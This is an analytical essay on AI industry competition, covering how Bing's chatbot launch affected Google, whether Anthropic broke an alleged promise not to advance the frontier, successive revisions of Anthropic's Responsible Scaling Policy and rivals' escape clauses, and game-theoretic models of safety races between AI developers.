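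Bing also had less effect on Google than Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, implied when he suggested that Microsoft had forced Google "to abandon their own caution". Google had decided to compete weeks before the Bing launch, because of ChatGPT, and had declared its code red in December. It announced Bard the day before the Bing launch, and may have chosen that day to get in ahead of Microsoft.

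### Why Microsoft had less to lose than Google

Google was protecting the largest search business in the world, while Microsoft was trying to take some of it. Bing had far fewer users to disappoint. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* notes that people had mocked it for years as an also-ran. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* voices a common suspicion that Microsoft had rushed the chatbot out to get more people using its search engine.

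Microsoft's treatment of smaller search engines fits this suspicion. Many of them pay to use Bing's results, and the Journal reported that Microsoft changed its rules to charge them much higher fees if they added an AI chatbot. DuckDuckGo took down its chatbot several weeks after announcing it.

Microsoft tested weaker versions of its chatbot for two years and launched when it had a model good enough to attract attention. That looks more like ordinary product development than restraint, since its leaders don't appear to have refused to release a chatbot on safety grounds, as Google's did with Meena. OpenAI was the company whose caution gave way. It wanted more time to train GPT-4 but had shared the model with Microsoft, which didn't want to wait.

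The early launch helped Bing, though perhaps less than Microsoft had hoped. Engadget reports an initial 15% rise in traffic and 750,000 downloads of the Bing app in its first week. By June, however, ChatGPT had nearly twice as many daily search sessions as Bing, according to figures the Journal took from the analytics firm YipitData.

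## Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Anthropic had not yet released the chatbot that reportedly worried OpenAI in November 2022. Many people who followed the company thought it was holding back on principle, and that it would train powerful models but never launch one that advanced the frontier. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised its largest version as the leading model, and some of those people accused the company of breaking a promise. The evidence that it made one consists of a published essay and several people's memories of private conversations.

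### What Anthropic put in writing

The best written evidence is *Core views on AI safety*, from 8 March 2023. In it, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research that makes models better across tasks, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It began releasing Claude only after publicly available models had partly caught up with it.

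None of this is a promise about future launches. But if the wide gap between Claude and the public state of the art was a reason to hold Claude back, a reader could fairly expect Anthropic to wait again the next time it had a model well ahead of everyone else's.

The same essay explains why Anthropic would avoid falling far behind. It says the company must make "every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that "excessive caution" would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. The essay calls this "a balancing act", which leaves the company free to change the balance later.

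Anthropic probably gave up a lot by holding Claude back in 2022. It had a working model at least five months before ChatGPT came out and might have had some of ChatGPT's success if it had released a chatbot first. The essay presents the decision as a choice to put research first and doesn't claim that Claude was too dangerous for the public. The surrounding passage suggests the company also didn't want to excite its competitors.

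Anthropic's pitch to investors changed a good deal between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it announced that it had raised $580 million, which it said would help build infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of large models. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck from the company's next funding round. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend a billion dollars on a "frontier model" ten times more powerful than any existing AI. In the deck, Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

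This is hard to reconcile with an intention to stay slightly behind. Some people who discussed the deck a year later thought Amodei must have misled either the investors or the people he had promised caution. Others thought that startups always exaggerate to investors, or that "anyone" meant new companies and not OpenAI. The last suggestion seems strained, because Anthropic was using the deck to seek billions of dollars to compete with OpenAI.

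A better defence is that the deck refers to training the best models, which doesn't require releasing them. Anthropic could hold back its best model, sell a slightly weaker one, and still be so far ahead that newcomers gave up. But investors would have had to accept that Anthropic might never sell its best product while it was ahead, and nothing in AIwire's summary suggests that the deck included this condition.

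### What Moskovitz and Gwern heard

The strongest evidence of a commitment comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor. After talking to Amodei, he believed Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", as quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about a later model. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, says he read Moskovitz's statement before it disappeared from public view.

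Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic's policy was to invest heavily in ever larger models and to build some at or beyond the frontier for safety research. It would give the public access only to "second-best models" and catch up only after another company raised the standard, so that it could stay competitive without adding to the race.

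The two accounts agree about launches, and they come from people with little in common. Gwern's is more detailed and less restrictive, since under it Anthropic could build the most capable model in the world as long as it didn't release it. But Gwern was recalling a conversation from 17 months earlier, and wrote about it only after reading what Moskovitz had said, which may have affected the memory. The date of Moskovitz's conversation is also unclear. If it was after September 2023, Anthropic couldn't easily argue that its Responsible Scaling Policy had already replaced the earlier strategy.

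Other people, including Ruben Bloom, had heard similar things, and not only from Amodei. One researcher remembered people at or close to Anthropic saying that it wouldn't advance the state of the art, though he hadn't asked for details. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that mentioned in passing that Anthropic hadn't pushed the frontier as OpenAI had. Gwern recalled that Altman used this remark as grounds for trying to remove her.

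Gwern also pointed out that Anthropic's first two public models fit the policy. Claude 2 could take in much longer texts than other good models, but it was clearly weaker than GPT-4. This is weak evidence, since a company that was simply behind would have released the same models. Anthropic's behaviour is informative only for periods when it had a model good enough to lead, apparently in 2022 and perhaps again in early 2024.

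### Whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. The launch text, reproduced by AIwire (2024), said that Opus, the largest of the three models, beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks used to compare models and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". *Model Card Claude 3* (2024), Anthropic's accompanying technical document, claimed "a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding". Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called it "a really big deal" that another company had at last beaten GPT-4 consistently, but noted that Anthropic had reported the scores itself.

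However, Anthropic had compared Opus with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on nearly every test. OpenAI had since updated GPT-4, most importantly with GPT-4 Turbo that November. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion, opens with a comparison of published scores in which GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4, but its headline claim didn't reflect this. *Claude doesn't want to die*, an essay from the day of the launch, concluded that the claim to have the best model was probably "clever marketing".

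The exception was GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that people can't easily answer by searching the web. Opus scored 50.4%, against 35.7% for an older version of GPT-4. Nobody had published a GPQA score for GPT-4 Turbo, but even the person who compiled the unfavourable comparison thought the gap was large enough that Opus was probably ahead.

Independent tests in the following days were mixed. One commenter gave several models 267 of the New York Times' Connections puzzles, in which players sort words into groups. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the next best model 17.7. Another commenter had argued that Claude 3 didn't substantially advance the frontier, then used it for a day in place of GPT-4. Claude 3 seemed noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning, although its published scores in those areas were lower. The commenter stood by the original claim but now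 thought Opus advanced the frontier "at least a little". According to Willison's price list, Opus cost one and a half times as much as GPT-4 Turbo to read text and two and a half times as much to write it.

Opus was therefore roughly level with the best public model, better at some things and worse at others. If Anthropic had promised only not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier, it could reasonably claim to have kept its promise. It would have more trouble claiming this under Gwern's version, because a company that releases only second-best models shouldn't launch one that many users will prefer to the best.

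Anthropic's advertising of Opus is harder to defend than its decision to release the model. One critic argued that if Opus didn't beat its rivals, the launch post was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled the people who expected it to hold back. The post also called being at the frontier of AI development "the most effective way to steer its trajectory towards positive societal outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with a preference for coming second.

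A company that claims to have the leading model can speed up a race even if its model is no better than a rival's. The researcher who had heard the assurances expected to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, and he could imagine someone at OpenAI responding to the loss of customers by telling colleagues to release their best models faster. He was guessing about OpenAI, but a cautious competitor's updated model could have sped up releases in this way if enough customers believed the advertisement.

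### How people at Anthropic responded

In the discussion of Claude 3, an Anthropic employee said that when he was considering joining the company, he never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. He had understood its strategy as a "more amorphous" one of thinking carefully about when to release models and improving them for the sake of safety research. He said the strategy had since become clearer, because the company would now train and deploy models only within its Responsible Scaling Policy.

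He is a credible witness to what he was told, but the fact that he heard no promise doesn't show that Moskovitz and Gwern misheard one. His account of the policy also implies a change. A rule against leading the race limits what a company does relative to its rivals, whereas under the policy the company might have to pause only when its own models became dangerous, so it could comply fully and still be far ahead.

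The critics replied that the policy hadn't announced any such change. One of them had believed that Anthropic meant to stay at or behind the frontier, and had read the policy as adding safety conditions to that plan. The text fit both readings. Gwern concluded that the right response would have been to read the policy more carefully, but also planned to stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while.

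Arnold later raised Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some told him that there had never been an explicit commitment, but that holding back might have been one of the company's "de facto strategic priorities at the time". The group agreed that the misunderstanding was strange, and Arnold regretted letting the conversation move on.

Arnold listed several possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what Amodei said, or Amodei might have expressed himself badly. Amodei might also have changed his mind, chosen reassuring words that committed him to nothing, lied, or deceived himself. Arnold thinks even careless wording would be serious from someone who was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. He also thinks outsiders don't need to know which of the worse explanations is true, because each is a reason to trust Amodei's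 reassurances less. The employees had told Arnold that they found Amodei's answers to hard questions inside the company compelling. Arnold replied that if Amodei is good at giving clever people false comfort, they should be more suspicious of feeling reassured.

The warning is fair, but it would make almost any answer from Amodei count against him. A clear public statement would be better evidence than how convincing he is in a meeting, because anyone could later compare it with what Anthropic did.

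### The company's position since Claude 3

Anthropic still hadn't made such a statement when it launched its next major model in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* accepts that staying behind the frontier was "not a hard public commitment" and that Anthropic might reasonably not feel bound by it. It criticizes the company for not clarifying what it was committed to, even after the confusion three months earlier.

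Anthropic later made bolder claims than it had for Claude 3. On its home page, *AI research and products that put safety at the frontier*, it introduced Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, as "the best model in the world for coding, agents, computer use, and enterprise workflows". (Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.) This is also advertising, but it is inconsistent with a policy of releasing only second-best models in the areas that mattered most to Anthropic's customers.

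By 2026 Amodei was claiming that Anthropic's models were several months ahead, and he said the company had given up much of that lead by holding back Mythos. He also thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this lead would be about as large as any of them gets. Keeping Mythos from most customers resembles the policy Gwern described, in which Anthropic trains the best model but sells a weaker one. But Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what hackers might do with it, and has not suggested that it would withhold a safe model merely because it was ahead.

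The company has not sounded like a reluctant competitor either. When it released new models at the start of September 2026, it promised that users with medical or biology questions would run into its safeguards 85% less often. At the time, OpenAI was warning customers that its new model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes Anthropic's tone as the more commercially friendly of the two. Fewer interruptions could mean that the safeguards had become more accurate, so the promise is better evidence of how Anthropic wanted to appear than of how careful it was.

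### Which explanation fits best

The harshest explanation is that Anthropic broke a promise. This requires both a firm promise and a launch that violated it. Such a launch is easy to find by late 2025, going by Anthropic's own description of its models. A firm promise is much more doubtful, because the only evidence is what people remember of conversations. Moskovitz's use of the word "commitment" matters, but nobody has produced a message or document in which Anthropic used it about the frontier.

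Anthropic may have intended, rather than promised, not to push the frontier, and then changed its mind. The employees' talk of "de facto strategic priorities" fits this, as does the contrast between what the company told investors in 2022 and in 2023. One commenter guessed that Anthropic gave up the intention in late 2022 or early 2023, when ChatGPT had greatly increased competition. But in March 2023, only a month before the pitch deck became public, the company published an essay saying it did not want to speed up AI progress. Either its leaders saw no conflict between the two, perhaps because they still thought of training and release as separate matters, or the essay described a caution they were already abandoning.

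A commenter sympathetic to Anthropic thought people in the LessWrong community tend to take statements of intent as vows. In his view, they had treated "one offhand line in a blog post" and a few impressions as a serious promise. Someone else found it absurd that anyone had expected a company with billions of dollars of investment to refuse to advance its own field. But Anthropic's critics had heard the assurances from employees over several years, and looked for written evidence only after Claude 3. And when the company was founded in 2021, there was no multibillion-dollar race to build chatbots, so the expectation sounded less absurd than it did later.

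The evidence is stronger that Anthropic left a false impression uncorrected. Many people shared that impression, and it helped the company, since engineers who worry about AI are more willing to work somewhere they think isn't racing. After March 2024, Anthropic almost certainly knew about it. The sympathetic commenter didn't blame the company for keeping quiet, given how hostile the reaction to its statements had been. But Anthropic could have corrected the impression with a short note that either denied there had ever been a commitment or explained why the commitment had ended.

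Gwern's account allows a more generous explanation, in which Anthropic followed its rivals closely until they sped up and then had to speed up too. The release of the first Claude fits this well. Anthropic held Claude back while it was well ahead of what the public could use, and released it once the gap had narrowed. Anthropic gave its rivals' progress as the reason, which is good evidence that competitors affected the decision. But on this account it was applying its rule, not abandoning it. Anthropic may also have needed the money, since FTX, which had supplied $500 million of the roughly $704 million it had raised, went bankrupt in November 2022.

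Claude 3 also fits this explanation, apart from its advertising, since it came almost a year after GPT-4 and was about as good as the updated version. The later models don't fit, so Anthropic must have stopped merely following at some point, if that was ever its policy. There is no good evidence that a rival's move made it stop. No Anthropic memo has surfaced like the one in which Google told its staff that ChatGPT had changed their priorities, and in the Claude 3 launch post Anthropic justified being at the frontier as a way to influence AI's development, without blaming competitors.

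The closest thing to such evidence is the pitch deck's warning that the best companies would soon be too far ahead to catch. This could mean that Anthropic feared falling behind or that it hoped to pull ahead. Either way, Gwern remembers Amodei describing plans in October 2022 to build models at or beyond the frontier, so Anthropic's ambition to build them seems to have preceded ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have changed its willingness to sell them.

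## Whether a written safety policy binds when rivals do not follow

Anthropic's promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy are public, whereas its private statements about the frontier are known only from people's recollections. The company published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, it promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, but in the later versions it mostly promises to explain its decision if it continues.

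### The promise of September 2023

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It would test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as computing power. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level, so that a fourfold increase between tests wouldn't take the model past that level.

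If a test triggered a warning before the stricter safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and check whether the test was too cautious. If the warning was justified, training couldn't resume until the safeguards against theft were in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

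Anthropic's written safety policy made almost no allowance for rivals' behaviour. A footnote said that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was for "a situation of extreme emergency" in which AI could help with defence, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A competitor releasing a careless product would not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments.

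Others favoured a wider exception from the start. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the general idea of such policies, and his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes METR's 2023 post introducing them. METR suggested that a careful developer could continue if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

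### The wider clause of October 2024

Anthropic moved closer to METR's suggestion in the second version of its policy. It still promised to pause training if a new model needed stricter security that wasn't ready. But under a new footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

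The new footnote reversed the one from 2023 by allowing Anthropic to cite a rival's recklessness as an excuse for its own. The list of notable changes at the end of the document didn't mention this, and the summary at the front still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only the summary would reasonably have thought the promise was firm.

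### The security standard of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard. ASL-3 required strong protection against the theft of model weights, including theft by employees. The 2024 version excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, and therefore the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defined these insiders as people who had regular access to the systems that process model weights, or who could ask for temporary access.

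Anthropic argues in its change log that the main danger at this level is that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thinks this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, which bypasses a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that so few employees could steal a model that they add little to the risk. The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the small number of potential thieves is less reassuring, because one of them could publish the weights for everyone.

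Karnofsky recalls confusion about what the standard required. Some people thought that even technical staff with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. But the time available depended on when the company wanted to release Opus 4, and its policy required it to restrict a model that it couldn't adequately protect. Anthropic may have been correcting a badly drafted standard or narrowing it to meet a launch date. There is no evidence that competition from a particular rival determined that date.

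Another promise was to define each new safety level before reaching the one below it. According to the change log, that promise ended in March 2025, two months before the release of Opus 4.

### What replaced the pause commitment

In the 24 February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For some dangers the two are almost the same. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do, and it expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation.

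The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is much wider for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of its development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically and publish what it finds.

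Suppose Anthropic builds this model with security that would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence agency. In 2024, the company expected to require protection against state hackers at this point, so it would probably have had to pause or use the escape clause. Under the new policy, it can usually continue while the security research goes on.

Anthropic now sets out its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades its own progress. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't meet it. Karnofsky thinks achievable goals will motivate people better, much as a runner goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. He accepts that fear of embarrassment is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training.

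Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant further risks. In it, Anthropic must explain whether the models' benefits justify their dangers. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument that rivals' models make the world dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The reasoning in the 2024 escape clause is therefore now part of a regular procedure, with more disclosure than before.

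In their assessment for GovAI, Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't carry out the plans that don't depend on rivals.

### The three commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's new policy still includes some promises to delay. An appendix contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research.

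Under the July 2026 version, a model qualifies if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

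Anthropic has promised to delay for safety while it has a lead, but not to fall behind. Suppose that in January it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will have one for a year, and no strong argument yet that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument. But if it learns in May that a rival is only weeks away, the obligation ends, even if the safety problem remains.

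This would be valuable if Anthropic ever had such a lead and knew it. But companies keep their best models secret for a while, so Anthropic would find it hard to get clear evidence about all of them, and that uncertainty leaves it free to go ahead. A lead with a less capable model doesn't count. The lead of several months that Amodei claimed in 2026 wouldn't have been enough on its own.

Suppose two rivals have highly capable models and can show that they have contained the risk, but Anthropic can't. Under its policy, Anthropic must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But this commitment requires strong evidence that *all* such competitors are being careful, so it would no longer apply if a third rival had an equally capable model and no convincing safety argument. The developer with the weakest protections could therefore still set the pace, as Anthropic feared.

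Under the "general upleveling" commitment, if OpenAI found a much better way to block requests for help with weapons, and Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to do so. This applies to ordinary models as well as highly capable ones, but Anthropic needn't delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome the commitment and hope other companies will copy it. It is probably the easiest of the three to keep, because it never requires Anthropic to accept much higher costs than its rival.

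None of these commitments applies when rivals are close behind and have weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, Anthropic can continue or stop as it sees fit. In April 2026 it added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The change log describes that day's revisions as mostly clarifications. The delay in November 2026 was voluntary in the sense that the policy left the decision to Anthropic.

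Anthropic also made parts of its policy stricter. Since late April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July the company committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version. But it also narrowed its promise to share the fully unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

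The July revision also clarified when AI progress counts as having doubled in speed. If AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress slow down by as much, the overall trend might simply continue, so Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold. That is a defensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic's strongest remaining promises depend on that threshold, so by reinterpreting it, Anthropic can change when the promises apply without rewording them.

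### What the rewrite weakened

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it kept all the safeguards it was already using. Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than GovAI, say the rewrite weakened only what the company had promised to do later. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment and its firm plan to protect future models from theft by states. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models.

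A less noticed change concerned AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has only a much higher threshold. Williams and Freund point out that a Risk Report may contain some of the same analysis, but Anthropic no longer has to reach a favourable conclusion before it continues.

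In the rewrite, Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with references to cyberattacks, and gave no reason. Cyberattacks had never been a formal category, but Anthropic had listed them as a danger under active assessment. That spring, Anthropic held back Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks, even though its main safety policy no longer mentioned them. A company's written commitments can therefore be a poor guide to what it will withhold.

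Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else. For instance, it could have set a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. These commitments would have been a fairly small burden, so fear of falling behind is a weak reason for leaving them out. They also argue that if Anthropic really faces a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

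### Whether this was a collapse under pressure

In the July version of its safety policy, Anthropic kept its statement that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky attributed the rewrite mainly to design flaws, while Kaplan cited competitors.

Karnofsky worried most that Anthropic's old safety policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he didn't want it to have to keep resisting that pressure.

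That pressure came largely from how much a company would lose by pausing, which would be much less if every company paused. Karnofsky writes that a long slowdown might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would behave similarly. Competition therefore helped make the old design unworkable, even though no rival's launch or policy change prompted the rewrite. When Anthropic announced the change, it similarly cited ambiguous evidence about risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company might be unable to meet alone.

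Anthropic could have kept the old promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky says this wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but he thought having two incompatible plans, one in the old policy and one in the new roadmap, would have confused staff. He also worried that dropping a promise at the last moment would teach other companies that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient, and he doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone.

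The argument about setting a bad example is not very convincing, because other companies could draw much the same lesson from a promise dropped a year early. But waiting would have kept Anthropic under the pressure Karnofsky describes, and he thought the last moment might come soon. An early rewrite also gave outsiders time to object before a dangerous model was ready.

Anthropic expected that it would not want to keep the promise and changed it in advance. This wasn't a collapse under competition in the strict sense, which requires that a rival moved first and caused the change. Habryka recalls telling people to assume that Anthropic would change its future security requirements before it had to meet them, and says many employees dismissed the idea.

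The policy influenced Anthropic while the burden of following it was manageable. Karnofsky is confident that the company wouldn't have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. The work needed help from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and the policy made it clear to them that this was an official goal. Habryka doubts that the result matters much. He believes someone could get around the safeguards on basically any model with about ten hours of effort, though he admits he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

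Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. It removed the commitment to pause before reaching the far more expensive levels, so the commitment was never tested in a case where keeping it would have gone against the company's interests. Outsiders would have had little power to enforce it. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe. The company handles its legal obligations in separate documents.

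### Escape clauses at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. This provision is narrower in one way than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which could apply when a rival was merely about to build a dangerous model.

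Google DeepMind and Meta took rivals into account in less obvious ways. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would do much less good if only some companies adopted them. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would *uniquely* make a catastrophe possible. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique.

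Anthropic never invoked its clause, since it replaced the policy first. OpenAI would break its own rules if it used its clause quietly. Meta wouldn't need to invoke anything, because a rival's release could change how Meta classified its own model. So rivals could have an effect even if no company ever announces that it is lowering its safeguards because of them.

Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic's rewrite would give others an excuse to weaken their promises. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and many had modelled them on Anthropic's. The two researchers were particularly worried that companies would copy the looser commitments but not the Risk Reports and the roadmap. Karnofsky hopes that others will copy the whole approach. He thinks little would be lost, since he doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own just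 because of such a policy.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta made their promises depend on rivals about a year before Anthropic's rewrite, so they didn't need its example. Their provisions came after Anthropic's October 2024 footnote, but the companies didn't necessarily copy it, since METR had recommended such flexibility in 2023. For the same reason, if one of them weakens its policy further, the timing alone won't show that Anthropic was responsible.

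## How competition wears down caution inside a company

A company can become less careful without rewriting its safety policy. It can cut testing from months to a week, accept a lower score, or treat an unclear result as good enough. Outsiders seldom hear about these decisions, and each may look too small to matter. Researchers have used mathematics to explain why a close rival would encourage such decisions, and a few have watched people play simplified AI races. There is less evidence from real companies, and it is much stronger for some kinds of decision than for others.

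### Why a lead makes safety affordable

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

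A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss a team feels if its rival wins. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its chance of success, and so its payoff, would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

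s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of slightly less than 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it stays behind. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower now gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would overtake if doing so left it any chance of success.

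Both teams in this example are equally conscientious. The leader takes risks because the follower is close and both hate to lose. If the follower halves the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety also halves, even though the follower hasn't released anything. Similarly, a real company might cut corners because of what it thinks a rival is about to do. OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT's release because of rumours about Anthropic.

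### More teams and more information

In the full version, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A higher µ means that skill matters more and that teams gain less by cutting safety. If µ is 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
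| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. When teams know each other's capability, this is because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

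The race is safest when the teams know nothing, not even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies know more, since they can at least test one another's public models. But more knowledge doesn't always make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5, the teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

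These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The three researchers acknowledge that real teams would have only a rough idea of each other's capability and might dislike some rivals more than others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team.

The race also omits much of what AI companies do. The teams choose their safety level once and can't earn money along the way, pause or make agreements. In the race, a careless team that loses does no harm, whereas Anthropic's argument for staying in the race to build AI depends partly on the harm that developers with weak safeguards could do.

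### When companies can watch each other

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) In the paper's model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, presumably because a firm that dropped out would still face the danger from the others.

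*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that rivals deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be. As in Grace's games, a company can't escape a shared disaster by waiting if its rival goes ahead.

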